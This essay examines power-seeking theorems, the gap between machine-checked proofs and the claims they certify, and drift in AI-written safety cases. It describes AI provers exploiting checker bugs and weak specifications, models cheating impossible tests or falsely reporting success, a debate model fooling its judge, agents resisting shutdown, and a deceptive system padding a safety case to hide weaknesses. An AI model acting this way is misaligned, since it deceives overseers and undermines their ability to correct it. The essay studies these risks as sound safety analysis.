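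## Do theorems about ideal agents show that AI will seek power?

People sometimes cite theorems about what an ideal agent would choose as proof that capable AI systems will seek power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued informally in 2012 that some things, such as resources and self-preservation, would help an agent achieve almost any goal, so a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Philosophers call this the instrumental convergence thesis. In 2016 Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares formalized it, assuming that an agent's goals depend on resources. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, dropped that assumption and developed the first formal theory of what optimal agents tend to do.

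### Counting goals

The theorems are about Markov decision processes, which have a finite set of states, a set of actions, and a rule giving the probability of each next state given the current state and action. The agent always knows which state it is in. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and a discount rate *γ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. At 0.5, a reward one step away counts half as much as a reward now. A policy chooses an action in every state, and an optimal policy earns the highest expected total of discounted rewards.

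Suppose an agent starts in front of two buttons. "Off" leads to a shutdown state that the agent can never leave. "On" leads to a corridor with three rooms, A, B and C, and the agent must enter one and stay there. Nobody knows the agent's reward function, so each state gets an independent random reward between 0 and 1.

For a patient agent, with *γ* close to 1, almost all of the return comes from the end state, because the agent collects that state's reward forever. Each of the four end states is equally likely to have the highest reward, so pressing Off is optimal for about a quarter of reward functions and pressing On for about three quarters. For an agent with *γ* close to 0, the choice depends almost entirely on whether the shutdown state or the corridor has the higher reward, so each button is optimal for about half of reward functions. In general, On is optimal with probability 1/2 +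 *γ*/4.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there. If *V*(*s*, *R*) is the highest total an agent can earn from state *s* under reward function *R*, then:

POWER(*s*) = (1 − *γ*)/*γ* × average over *R* of [*V*(*s*, *R*) − *R*(*s*)]

The subtraction removes the reward for already being in *s*, and the fraction rescales the total to a reward per step. In the shutdown state the agent has no choices, so POWER is the average of one random reward, 1/2. In the corridor the agent can pick the best of three rewards, which averages 3/4. Pressing On leads to more POWER, so by this definition it is the power-seeking action.

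The result does not depend on the rewards being random. If a reward function makes Off best for a patient agent, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for any one of the three rooms makes On best. For example, the rewards 10, 6, 3 and 1 can be assigned to shutdown and the three rooms in 24 ways. Off is best in the 6 where shutdown gets 10, and On is best in the other 18.

According to the general theorem, if one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, at least as many arrangements of any reward function favour the larger set as the smaller. The theorem also requires the two sets to be suitably separate from the agent's other outcomes, and the agent to maximise its average reward. Turner and colleagues apply it to the video game Pac-Man. Being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of outcomes available, so most reward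 functions favour avoiding the ghost. An agent facing shutdown is in a similar position.

But optimal agents don't always seek POWER. In another of their examples, one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the second action is optimal for two thirds of reward functions because the first is a detour on the way to most goals.

### From the theorem to a trained system

The three-line test separates this theorem from the conclusion that trained AI systems will seek power over people. Getting from one to the other takes at least four bridge premises:

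| Bridge premise | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|
| The system acts optimally, or close to it | Learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated surroundings |
| Training produces goals in roughly the proportions that the theorem counts | Developers choose rewards deliberately, and a system may not adopt its reward as its goal |
| The real situation has the required symmetry | Shutdown may not be one outcome among many |
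| POWER is the kind of power that people worry about | An agent can gain options without taking any from people |

The premise about goals seems the weakest. The theorem gives each arrangement of rewards equal weight, but developers don't choose at random. Most arrangements of letters are nonsense, but that doesn't mean a page someone wrote is likely to be nonsense. A developer who wants the agent to accept shutdown will look for one of the six arrangements that favour Off. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but reply that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage bad power-seeking. That worry is reasonable, but it depends on how precisely developers can choose rewards, which the theorem doesn't address.

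The symmetry premise depends on how someone describes the situation. If the agent can hand over its work in three ways before it shuts down, and its rewards distinguish between them, the Off branch also has three end states, and half of all reward functions favour each button. Whether a real shutdown is more like one outcome or many depends on what the agent cares about.

The last premise is about the word "power". An agent that can choose between three rooms has more POWER than one that is switched off, but that is no reason to fear it. Turner and colleagues write that they don't yet formally understand when, or whether, POWER-seeking agents tend to disempower others, and that they have not proved that superintelligent agents will seek power.

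### Agents that are not optimal

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces the optimality premise with a weaker one called retargetability. It applies to any procedure that makes a choice based on a setting, such as a reward function. The procedure is retargetable from a small set of outcomes to a larger one if, whenever a setting makes it choose from the small set, rearranging that setting makes it choose from the larger one. If each such setting has *n* rearrangements that do this, and all the rearranged settings are distinct, then at least *n* times as many settings lead to the larger set as to the smaller. In the example with two buttons, *n* is three.

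Optimal agents have this property, but so do some very crude procedures, such as picking an outcome at random. A procedure that always walks into the ghost doesn't have it, because changing its settings doesn't change what it does.

Turner and Tadepalli also expect better learning algorithms to be more retargetable. Their example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game with rare rewards. DQN, an algorithm published in 2015, explored too little to leave the first room, so no choice of reward function could make it seek treasure elsewhere. Algorithms that explore more can learn to fetch a sword from another room if it earns more reward than the key in the first. Today's language-model agents also seem retargetable, since a new instruction can give them a different goal. But people don't write their instructions at random either, so retargetability doesn't make the premise about goals more plausible.

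The result also depends on whether the agent's settings concern outcomes or actions. Suppose that at the start of the game only one of five actions, climbing down a ladder, saves the agent from death. If its goals are about what happens later, most of them favour climbing down. If its rewards attach to the five actions themselves, four fifths of the possible reward arrangements favour a different action, which leads to its death, so the same method of counting gives the opposite prediction. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions less worrying but also less useful in practice. They say their results may be no cause for concern in that case, or if the AI's goals already match people's interests, or if its decision procedure isn't retargetable.

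### Turner's own warning

Turner has since sharply criticized how people use the earlier result. In May 2023 he added a note to his explanation of it, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling the post correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". He objects that it gives a badly unrealistic picture of what rewards do in training. The theorem treats the reward function as the agent's goal, but in real training the reward is a signal that adjusts the network's internal numbers, and the trained network may end up pursuing something else, or nothing that resembles a single goal. He thinks his work with Tadepalli treats rewards more realistically.

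This warning concerns the bridge premises, so it doesn't affect the theorem's validity. It also doesn't show that trained systems are safe. A system might learn a goal other than its reward that still favours avoiding shutdown, and the theorem doesn't establish how likely that is.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, raises five challenges to theorems of this kind, including Turner's. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) distinguishes the claim that power would help agents achieve many goals from the claim that they will pursue it. Agents have several goals at once and won't always sacrifice the rest for one of them. An argument for catastrophe would have to show that AI agents care so little about the consequences that they would disempower humanity to gain power.

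Turner's framework partly answers this objection, because a reward function can include everything the agent cares about, so an optimal agent that presses On has already weighed the costs. But the framework also allows reward functions that heavily penalise harm to people, so the objection now depends on which reward functions training produces.

### Money pumps

Some people defend the optimality premise with coherence theorems, which they take to show that an agent that avoids sure losses must act as if it were maximising expected utility. Maximising expected utility means giving every outcome a value, weighting each value by its probability and choosing the action with the highest total. On this view, a capable AI would behave like the ideal agents in the power theorems, because its designers or its own experience would remove habits that lead to such losses.

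The standard illustration is a money pump. Suppose an agent decides where to store a firm's records. It prefers Dublin to Frankfurt, Frankfurt to London, and London to Dublin, and it will pay $50 each time to move the records somewhere it prefers. Starting from Dublin, it pays to move them to London, then to Frankfurt, then back to Dublin. The firm is now $150 poorer, and the agent can repeat the cycle until the money runs out.

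This argument rules out only circular preferences. It doesn't show which city is best, because there are several consistent ways to rank three options, and any of them avoids the loss. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* makes the same point with pizza toppings and taxi rides, and presents the argument as one case of a large family of coherence theorems that point to the same core properties.

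In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that no theorem states that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies (those worse than another available strategy) unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. He says that writers on AI safety have for years cited theorems as showing this, and that they are vague about which theorems they mean because being specific would have revealed the mistake.

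The gap is clearest in the best-known result, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. They showed that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain conditions, it acts as if it maximises expected utility. One condition is completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Because the theorem assumes completeness, it can't show that an agent with incomplete preferences will lose money.

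An agent with incomplete preferences can lose money, but it doesn't have to. Suppose it holds contract A and is offered contract B, which is so different that it has no preference between them. It also has no preference between B and A-minus, which is A with a $100 fee. It might swap A for B and then B for A-minus, and end up $100 worse off. It can prevent this by never accepting an option worse than one it has already given up. After giving up A, it refuses A-minus and keeps B.

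No single utility function can describe these preferences. If "no preference" meant equal value, B would have to be worth the same as both A and A-minus, although A is worth $100 more than A-minus. So an agent can avoid this loss without having the preferences of an expected-utility maximiser. This matters for safety because an agent with no preference between shutting down early and shutting down late might have no reason to give up anything to prevent shutdown.

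A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* objected that its title is plainly wrong, since the theorems Thornley discusses exist, and that the case against completeness needed to be stronger. The complaint about the title is partly a dispute over words. Thornley is right about the exact statement, but a defender could still hold that the money-pump arguments and the theorems together show that a capable agent would naturally end up maximizing expected utility. The rule about past options helps the defender a little, because after the first swap the agent behaves as if it ranked B above A-minus.

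Even if an agent's preferences are complete, coherence alone doesn't imply that it has the kind of long-term goals that make power useful, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. A robot that only twitches is perfectly rational if its utility function counts twitches. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) responds to the researcher Rohin Shah and other critics of the inference from coherence to such goals, arguing that coherence arguments still create a pressure in that direction. Such a pressure is plausible, because an agent that notices it is wasting resources on pointless moves has a reason to change, and so do its developers. But coherence arguments don't settle how strong the pressure is, or whether it leads to goals about the wider world or only to more consistent choices.

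### Random desires

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, asks what perfectly rational agents would choose if their desires were picked at random. He finds that they would tend to favour choices that leave less to chance, choices that preserve their present desires, and choices that leave them more choices later.

These biases can be small. Suppose an agent can have room A for certain, room B for certain, or a coin flip between C and D, and it values each room at a random number between 0 and 1. The coin flip is best about 29% of the time, compared with 35% for each certain room, because the average of two random values is rarely very high. The biases can also conflict, for instance if keeping more options open means accepting more risk. Gallow has said he doesn't know which bias would be stronger in a particular decision, and he thinks they give at best weak support to the claim that superintelligence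 will probably lead to catastrophe.

Critics of Gallow's paper object that real desires are not random in this way, since an agent usually values similar situations similarly. He answers that anyone who objects to his way of spreading probability over desires should say which way is right. This is a fair reply to someone who claims that most goals favour power, because "most" is undefined without a way of counting them. To predict real systems, though, both sides need to know how training shapes desires.

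The bias towards preserving desires is also disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that rationality in pursuing goals does not require an agent to keep the goals it has. If this is right, an agent that let its developers change its goals would not be making a mistake. Real systems could still resist such changes for other reasons, such as training that rewarded persistence.

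In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) concludes that the thesis is at least partly true but may have little predictive use, because options are hard to rank by power without knowing the agent's final goals. If one option gives the invoice agent a larger budget and another gives it more passwords, which one gives it more power depends on what the agent wants to do.

Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. This makes sense because, ignoring costs and delays, an option that would let an agent bring about any outcome is at least as good as the alternatives for every goal. The thesis is therefore more informative about the situation that worries people most than about a system like the invoice agent, which has no chance of such power.

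### What the theorems are good for

The power theorems show that an agent with no survival instinct can still avoid shutdown because of how its options are arranged. This answers one common objection, that fears of power-seeking only project human instincts onto machines, but it doesn't settle whether AI will seek power.

They also show developers which features to change. In the example with two buttons, lowering *γ* from 0.99 to 0.1 cuts the share of goals that favour On from about 75% to 52.5%. An agent that cares only about the next few steps has less reason to keep its options open. Attaching rewards to actions instead of distant outcomes, or training an agent to have no preference about when it shuts down, might also help. Each of these changes would probably make the agent less useful for long tasks.

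The bridge premises are claims about real systems, so experiments can test them. In Kenton and colleagues' debate experiments, a model learned to fool its judge, which suggests that hard training can make a system behave much as if it were pursuing its reward, at least on tasks like those in training. The result doesn't show that the system would seek that reward elsewhere, or take control of anything to get it.

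The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is evidence that agents can gain access they were not meant to have. But a single incident can't show how common such behaviour is across goals, which is what "most" refers to in the theorems. An experiment closer to the theory would run the same agent many times in an isolated copy of its working environment and vary only the task. Shutdown would block the task in some runs, make no difference to it in others, and complete it in the rest.

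If the agent resisted only when shutdown blocked its task, resistance would look like a means to an end, as Bostrom expected. If it resisted in all three conditions, training would probably have produced the resistance more directly, and a theorem about optimal choice would explain it poorly. If it accepted shutdown throughout, developers might have succeeded in giving it one of the rarer goals, or the agent might have recognised the test.

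## Can a correct machine-checked proof establish the wrong claim?

The power theorems are correct, but people cite them for more than their definitions support. Someone who describes a verified program in one line of English can likewise claim more than the proof supports.

### What a proof checker certifies

Lean, the program that Irving used on drafts of the debate proof, checks proofs with a small core called the kernel. The kernel receives a statement, the definitions it uses and a proposed proof, and accepts the proof only if every step follows by the rules of Lean's logic. In the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, the developers separate two questions: whether a theorem has a valid proof, and what its statement means. For the first question they describe four increasingly strict checks:

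1. The editor marks the theorem as proved.
2. A command lists the axioms behind the proof, which exposes steps that someone skipped. It also exposes added axioms, which need separate scrutiny because Lean cannot check that they are consistent.
3. A separate tool runs the stored proofs through the kernel again.
4. A tool called comparator builds the proof in a sandbox and checks that it proves exactly the statement in a file the reader trusts.

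The fourth check is for proofs that may have been written to mislead, and the developers include unreviewed AI-generated proofs in this group. Even after this check, they list human error in the theorem statement as one of the remaining risks.

### Four statements about the invoice program

Suppose the firm adds a second rule to its invoice program, which now also refuses any payment that would take the month's total above $100,000. An AI system writes the new code, a formal statement and a proof, and reports that it has proved the monthly limit. Let *r* be a list of payment requests and released(*r*) the list of payments the program makes in response. Each of these statements would pass the checker:

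1. **Monthly total.** For every *r*, the payments in released(*r*) add up to at most $100,000.
2. **Single payment.** For every *r*, each payment in released(*r*) is at most $100,000.
3. **Impossible condition.** If every amount is at most $10,000, then for every *r* the payments in released(*r*) add up to at most $100,000.
4. **Empty list.** Define released(*r*) as the empty list. For every *r*, the payments in released(*r*) add up to at most $100,000.

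The monthly-total statement is the one the firm wanted, but it covers a calendar month only if *r* contains all of that month's requests. If the program restarts on the 15th and begins a new list, it can release $100,000 in each half of the month without contradicting the theorem.

The single-payment statement is true but weaker than the requirement. The firm's old program, which had only the $10,000 cap, also satisfies the statement, even though that program could release 200 payments of $10,000 in a month. A busy reviewer might miss the difference because the statement includes the expected $100,000 figure.

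In the impossible-condition statement, the AI system presumably should have written "every amount in *r*". "Every amount" covers all numbers, including 10,001, so the condition is never true. A statement of the form "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so this one holds whatever the program does. It would still hold with $1 in place of $100,000. A theorem is called vacuous when it is true only because its conditions can never be met or its definitions are empty. Listing the axioms doesn't reveal this problem, because an assumption inside a statement doesn't count as an axiom. In a Lean community (2022) chat, Yakov Pechersky assumed that 1 = 2, proved that 3 = 4, and showed that Lean listed no axioms.

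The empty-list theorem is vacuous too, because the real program doesn't appear in it. The sum of no payments is zero. A programmer might write such a definition as a placeholder and forget to replace it. The theorem is worded exactly like the monthly-total theorem, so a reviewer who didn't look up the definition would see nothing wrong.

Lean's conventions can also make a statement trivially true. On the natural numbers (0, 1, 2, ...), Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0. If the AI system had used natural numbers to prove that "$100,000 minus the total released is never negative", the theorem would hold even for a program that released a billion dollars.

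### Faulty statements in published collections

Mistakes like these occur in the problem collections that researchers use to test AI provers. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, audited five such collections for Lean. Their automatic checks raised 4,833 warnings across about 10,000 problems, including duplicates. In 398 cases the computer could certify the defect, for instance by finding a counterexample or showing that the conditions contradict each other. Half of the 398 were unproved axioms in a single collection, so the total doesn't give a typical error rate. The automatic checks can't determine whether a statement matches the English problem.

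One of the contradictions involved a problem about repeating sequences. The formal version was supposed to make *N* the shortest period, so it required that no smaller number be a period. But zero counted as a period under the definition, so nothing could meet the conditions.

Experts can miss that a formal statement is weaker than the claim it is meant to express. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, and volunteers have translated many of them into Lean. An AI system called Aristotle solved the Lean version of Problem 124, which turned out to be easier than the question Erdős had intended. Nobody noticed the mistake until the system found a trivial proof.

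Faults can make a formal statement too strong as well as too weak. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that were impossible to prove. Of two AI provers that had solved none of the originals, one then solved three and the other solved two. An unprovable statement wastes effort, but one that is too weak is more dangerous to a safety case, because the proof succeeds and nobody has a reason to recheck the statement.

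### Formalised and unformalised mathematics

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI said that the unformalised results could contain errors. A reader of an unformalised manuscript has to check every step of the argument. With a Lean proof of the main theorem, the reader can concentrate on the statement and its definitions. These are usually much shorter than the argument, but checking them still takes an expert.

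An earlier release, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, has a Lean certificate for every result. The same model found the arguments, helped people write the manuscripts and produced the certificates. If the model misread a problem, the manuscript and the Lean statement could share the mistake, so someone should compare the Lean statement with the original problem as well as with the manuscript. Mathematicians can do this for well-known problems because they have agreed on the definitions, but safety engineers often have no agreed definitions to check against.

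### Can AI systems write the right statement?

Autoformalization is the use of an AI system to translate ordinary language into a formal statement or proof. *CLEVER* (2025) tests it on 161 small programming exercises. The system must read an English description, write a Lean specification, and prove that this specification is equivalent to a hidden one written by a person. It must then write a program and prove that the program meets the hidden specification. *VERINA* (2025) also compares an AI system's specification with a reference, but relies on tests when an automated prover can't settle the comparison.

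In the first tests on CLEVER's 161 problems, the best systems wrote an acceptable specification for 3 and a proved program for 14, and completed 1 from end to end. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) repeated the exercise with newer AI agents in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, and the agents completed up to 59. The paper also reports that 80 of the 161 hidden specifications were arguably wrong, and CLEVER's creators accepted every finding. The most common mistakes included writing "P and Q" where the specification's author meant "if P, then Q".

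The table shows results for the problems with sound references. The agents had two attempts at each specification and one at each program.

| AI model | Specification judged a valid reading | Specification proved equivalent to the reference | Program proved to meet the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77 of 80 | 61 of 80 | 70 of 78 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73 of 80 | 58 of 80 | 72 of 78 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63 of 80 | 44 of 80 | 53 of 78 |

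Whether writing specifications is harder than writing proofs depends on how the specifications are scored. The agents did worse on specifications than on proofs when the specifications had to match the reference, and about as well or better when a sensible alternative reading also counted. But the agents judged which readings were valid, and Sosso and colleagues systematically inspected only Claude's work.

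The faulty references show most clearly that a correct proof can establish the wrong claim. Claude proved programs correct against 34 of them, GPT-5.4 against 33 and Kimi against 24, which is nearly a third of each model's successful proofs. All of these proofs were valid, but the auditors thought the claims they established were wrong.

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tests AI-written specifications without using reference specifications. It covers 581 problems from the programming contest site Codeforces and turns each specification into code that can be run on examples. A good specification must accept valid inputs and correct outputs, and reject invalid inputs and wrong outputs. Many of the examples came from contestants' attempts to break each other's programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro's specifications passed every test on 77.8% of problems, compared with 51.1% and 57.8%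 for two other leading models and 21.5–25.5% for three open models. Without the examples that a specification should reject, GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 77% instead of 58%.

Agarwal and colleagues also found that GPT-5.3-Codex could write a Python program that passed tests for 153 of 187 problems for which it had written a faulty specification. This compares specifications with code, not with proofs, but it suggests that the model often understood the problem well enough to solve it and failed to state precisely what counted as a solution.

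An AI system that sees a program while writing its specification may copy the program's mistakes. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three models 903 faulty C programs and their English requirements, without saying that the programs were faulty. A faithful specification should make verification fail, but each model wrote a faithful specification for only about a quarter of the programs. In 185 of the 2,709 attempts, the faulty program passed verification, 74 times because the specification was too weak and 111 times because it followed the faulty code. These counts are approximate, because the specifications were sorted automatically and the labels agreed only moderately with human judgement.

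GPT-5.5 also wrote specifications for 500 correct programs. These passed verification for 183 programs when the model saw only the code, and for 126 when it also saw the requirement. More passed without the requirement, probably because a specification that restates the code is easy to prove. Such a specification would be worthless to the invoice firm, because if a typing error had set the monthly limit to $1,000,000, the specification would contain the same figure.

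### Exploiting loopholes

Developers often train AI provers by rewarding proofs that a checker accepts, so training can also reward proofs that exploit a flaw in the checking. At least three proofs credited to the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on a since-fixed bug in Lean that let an incomplete proof pass as finished. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) gives an example from the same model, a file that compiled and looked like a complete proof by induction but whose list of axioms revealed a missing step. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) reports that its model also produced fake proofs that compiled, and sorts the tricks into nine patterns. Its developers now compare the structure of each submission with that of the original problem.

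Stricter proof checking can stop tricks like these, but it can't stop a model from exploiting a weak statement, because the proof is then valid. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a programming task whose specification required only that the answer not be negative. Programs that returned a constant earned reward under specifications this weak. In other tasks, the supplied files contained a function that computed the answer, and the model called it.

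The risk is greater if the model also writes the specification. *SpecRL* (2026) trains models to do this and explains that an empty specification must get no reward, because it always passes verification and could otherwise score higher than a serious attempt that fails. The same incentive might influence whole safety arguments.

### Checking a single statement

Reviewers have several ways to test a statement before relying on its proof, apart from asking whether the claim matters to the safety case.

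Vacuity detection looks for a contradiction in the statement's conditions. A computer would quickly find one in the impossible-condition statement, since 10,001 is an amount above $10,000. But the check would not flag the single-payment and empty-list statements, which have no conditions, or a statement whose condition is possible but rare, such as "if *r* contains at most one request". Asking the AI system for an example also helps. The example would be a typical month that meets every condition and in which the program pays $90,000 of bills. The system can't produce one for the impossible condition, the empty list or the one-request condition.

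**Mutation** means changing the program on purpose and seeing whether the proof breaks. If the statement is still true after someone removes the monthly limit, it was never about the monthly limit. The table shows which statements remain true after three changes:

| Change to the program | Monthly total | Single payment | Impossible condition | Empty list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the monthly limit | False | True | True | True |
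| Remove both limits | False | False | True | True |
| Release nothing | True | True | True | True |

The last row shows that all four statements fail to require the program to pay genuine bills. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a specification for sorting requires only that the output be in order, so a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

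Mutation results need careful interpretation. A proof may break because its steps followed the old code, even though the statement is still true. Some changes also don't affect what the program does. Mutation misses mistakes that the program and the statement share. For example, the invoice program reads £9,000 as 9,000, and if neither the code nor the statement mentions currency, there is no line about currency to change.

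In back-translation, an AI system turns the formal statement back into English, and someone compares the result with the original requirement. The translator shouldn't see the requirement, because a reader who knows what a statement ought to mean tends to find that meaning in it. Amster and colleagues tested this on 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal statements, a third of which they had rewritten without changing the meaning. They scored each method by averaging the share of faithful statements it accepted and the share of faulty ones it rejected. Back-translation scored 87.9–93.1% across four formal languages, while a single model that saw both texts scored 79.6–84.0%. When the translator also saw the requirement, the share of faulty statements caught fell by 6 to 9 percentage points.

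Most of the improvement in the overall score came from wrongly rejecting fewer faithful statements. On Lean, back-translation caught 88.4% of the faulty statements, while a single model with the same list of common mistakes caught 95.9%. A safety reviewer would probably accept more false alarms to miss fewer faults. Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-5.3-Codex, acting as a judge, also missed faults, approving 49 of 191 faulty specifications it had written itself.

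Back-translation would expose the single-payment statement at once, since the English would read "no payment exceeds $100,000". It would expose the empty list only if the translator read the definition and mentioned it. It can't help if the original English is wrong. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) marks 18 of its 227 textbook statements as either false as written or missing their original context.

The fourth check is to have someone else write the specification from the same requirement, and then to prove that the two versions are equivalent for every possible program. The monthly-total and single-payment statements are both true of the current program, so they are trivially equivalent for that program alone, but the old program satisfies only the single-payment statement.

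CLEVER uses this check, and Sosso and colleagues found three ways it can go wrong. Two specifications can share a mistake, much as the specification and the test oracle can in Littlewood and Wright's model. Two specifications that no program can satisfy also count as equivalent, and Claude proved two such vacuous equivalences on faulty problems. Finally, two sound specifications can differ because the English description allows both, which happened in 13 problems.

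If one engineer takes "a month" to mean a calendar month and another takes it to mean any 30 days, the proof that their specifications are equivalent fails. That failure is useful to the firm, which then has to decide which meaning it wants. Under the calendar version, the program could release $100,000 on 31 March and another $100,000 on 1 April.

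## Do AI systems that write safety arguments drift towards what is easy to prove?

An AI system that writes a whole safety argument chooses which claims to prove, and it may come to favour claims it can prove over claims that matter. The argument could then support its top claim less and less, even if every proof were correct and every formal statement matched its English version.

### How drift would work

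Suppose the invoice firm has an AI system write the safety case for its payment agent, and rewards the system for every claim that a proof checker accepts:

1. The system proposes a batch of sub-claims. Some are about the program, such as "no payment has a negative amount" and "every payment appears in the log". Others are about the world, such as "at most ten payments a month are wrong".
2. The checker accepts many of the claims about the program. It can't accept the one about wrong payments, which depends on forgers.
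3. The firm keeps the accepted claims and gives them to the system as examples of good work.
4. The next batch contains more claims about the program and fewer about forgers.

Checking a proof takes seconds, but an expert may need hours to judge how much a claim contributes to the top claim. The firm therefore rarely makes that judgment, and nothing corrects the drift towards claims that are easy to prove.

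In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) describe the same imbalance in alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as intended. They call a task "crisp" if it has clear criteria for success, as proving a theorem does, and "fuzzy" if it doesn't. Any assessment of an advanced AI system includes at least two fuzzy tasks that people tend to get wrong. One is inferring from safe, measurable experiments how the system would behave in situations too dangerous to try. Another is combining many pieces of evidence whose errors may be related. In a safety case, these tasks link the sub-claims to the top claim.

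In most fields, later experiments expose mistakes in such judgements. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment research can't rely on this, because an overconfident assessment could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

### When selection weakens an argument

Keeping only provable claims can make an argument worse, depending on whether the claims that matter are easier or harder to prove than the rest.

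Suppose the system proposes 150 claims, of which 30 are relevant, meaning that establishing any one of them would reduce the firm's doubt about the top claim. The checker accepts proofs of 30% of the 120 irrelevant claims. The table varies the share of relevant claims that the system can prove. The last column assumes that each new batch of 150 has the same mix of relevant and irrelevant claims as those proved in the batch before.

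| Relevant claims that the system can prove | Claims proved in the first batch | Relevant claims among them | Relevant share after one round | Relevant share after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 48 | 12 | 25% | 51% |
| 30% | 45 | 9 | 20% | 20% |
| 20% | 42 | 6 | 14% | 3% |

Provability and relevance are only weakly related in every row, but repeated selection makes small differences large. The checker is a useful filter in the top row, but in the bottom row the argument drifts towards what is easy to prove.

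The firm wouldn't notice the drift by counting proofs. The number of proofs is similar in all three rows, and in the bottom row it rises slightly, from 42 in the first batch to 44 in the fifth, as the relevant claims disappear. The 24 relevant claims that the system couldn't prove in the first batch are no less doubtful once they are left out of the document.

The bottom row seems most likely for the invoice firm, because its main doubts are about forgers and the bank. The debate safety case is similar, since its blank boxes are all next to informal claims. A team verifying a compiler might be closer to the top row, because most of what matters about a compiler is a property of its code.

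### Checkers, reviewers and deception

Drift could have several causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

Selection by a checker can cause this drift without anyone intending it. The firm in the example would get the bottom row even if its system had no preferences and its reviewers never read the result. The remedy is to change the selection criteria. The firm could settle the list of sub-claims before anyone looks for proofs, keep the unproved ones in the document, and judge the case by its weakest claim.

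Another possible cause is that people prefer finished results. A report with 45 proofs looks better than one with 9 proofs and 21 open problems, even if the second is more honest. If developers train a system on reviewers' approval, it may learn to leave out the open problems. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this kind of training concentrates a system's mistakes where reviewers are least likely to notice them.

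They also cite developers' own figures showing that models present unfinished work as finished. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These figures don't show that reviewers' preferences caused the behaviour. There is even less evidence about reviewers of safety cases. In a 2025 talk, *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, Robin Bloomfield asked why he had preferred the "worse" safety report. This is one expert's observation about himself, but he has decades of experience, and a firm would rely on reviewers like him.

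A better proof checker wouldn't change what reviewers like. The firm could instead reward the system for reporting gaps, or ask reviewers to rate how much each claim matters before they learn which claims have proofs.

The last cause is deliberate deception. A deceptive system could fill a safety case with true, proved and harmless claims to draw attention away from a weakness. Fixing the list of claims in advance wouldn't help if the same system wrote the list. The firm would need people or a different system to write the list or a countercase, and monitors to look for signs of concealment. Bowkis and colleagues set deception aside and argue that misleading safety assessments are likely even without it.

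### Safety cases written by language models

Researchers have been testing language models on safety cases for several years, mostly on small examples. *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Lehman, 2025) surveyed 14 works on the subject for NASA. Seven proposed using models to write all or part of an argument, six to suggest defeaters, and four to translate parts of an argument into formal notation. Some proposed more than one use.

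Only eight of the 14 studies described any test of whether the idea worked. Some quizzed a model about notation, although the answers are in manuals on the internet. Six tested whether a model could reproduce something a person had written. In one of these, a model looked for defeaters to 58 propositions from an argument about the Large Hadron Collider, and fully identified more than half of the ones people had found. Graydon and Lehman object that the examples were far smaller than a real safety case, and were published before the models' training ended, so a model might have been repeating what it had read. They conclude that the studies haven't shown the approach works.

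Reproduction tests are also a poor way to find drift. They compare a model's argument with a person's, so they can reveal that the model left out a claim only if the person thought of it.

*Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (Ikhwantri and Marijan, 2026) comes closer by examining how the claims connect. It compares cases written by GPT-4o with human-written ones from two collections. GPT-4o's versions matched 99% of the human-written elements in one collection and 75% in the other. The links between elements agreed much less, scoring 0.18 and 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing and extra links.

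This is what drift might look like, because the links carry support up to the top claim. But the comparison is weak. It included only seven human-written cases. The original data contained GPT-4o's text without links, so Ikhwantri and Marijan had the model infer them in a separate step, and some of the disagreement may come from that step. Their matching method also pairs up elements without requiring a minimum similarity, so the 99% may be too high. None of these cases involved a proof checker, so selection for what is provable can't explain the result.

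Perhaps AI systems could supply the missing judgement about relevance. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) had four models review cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing. The models found some real problems, and DeepSeek-R1 did best. But they sometimes made things up, and many comments were too generic to help the writers, so Yu and colleagues still want people to refine the reviews. Today's best models are newer than these four and may do better.

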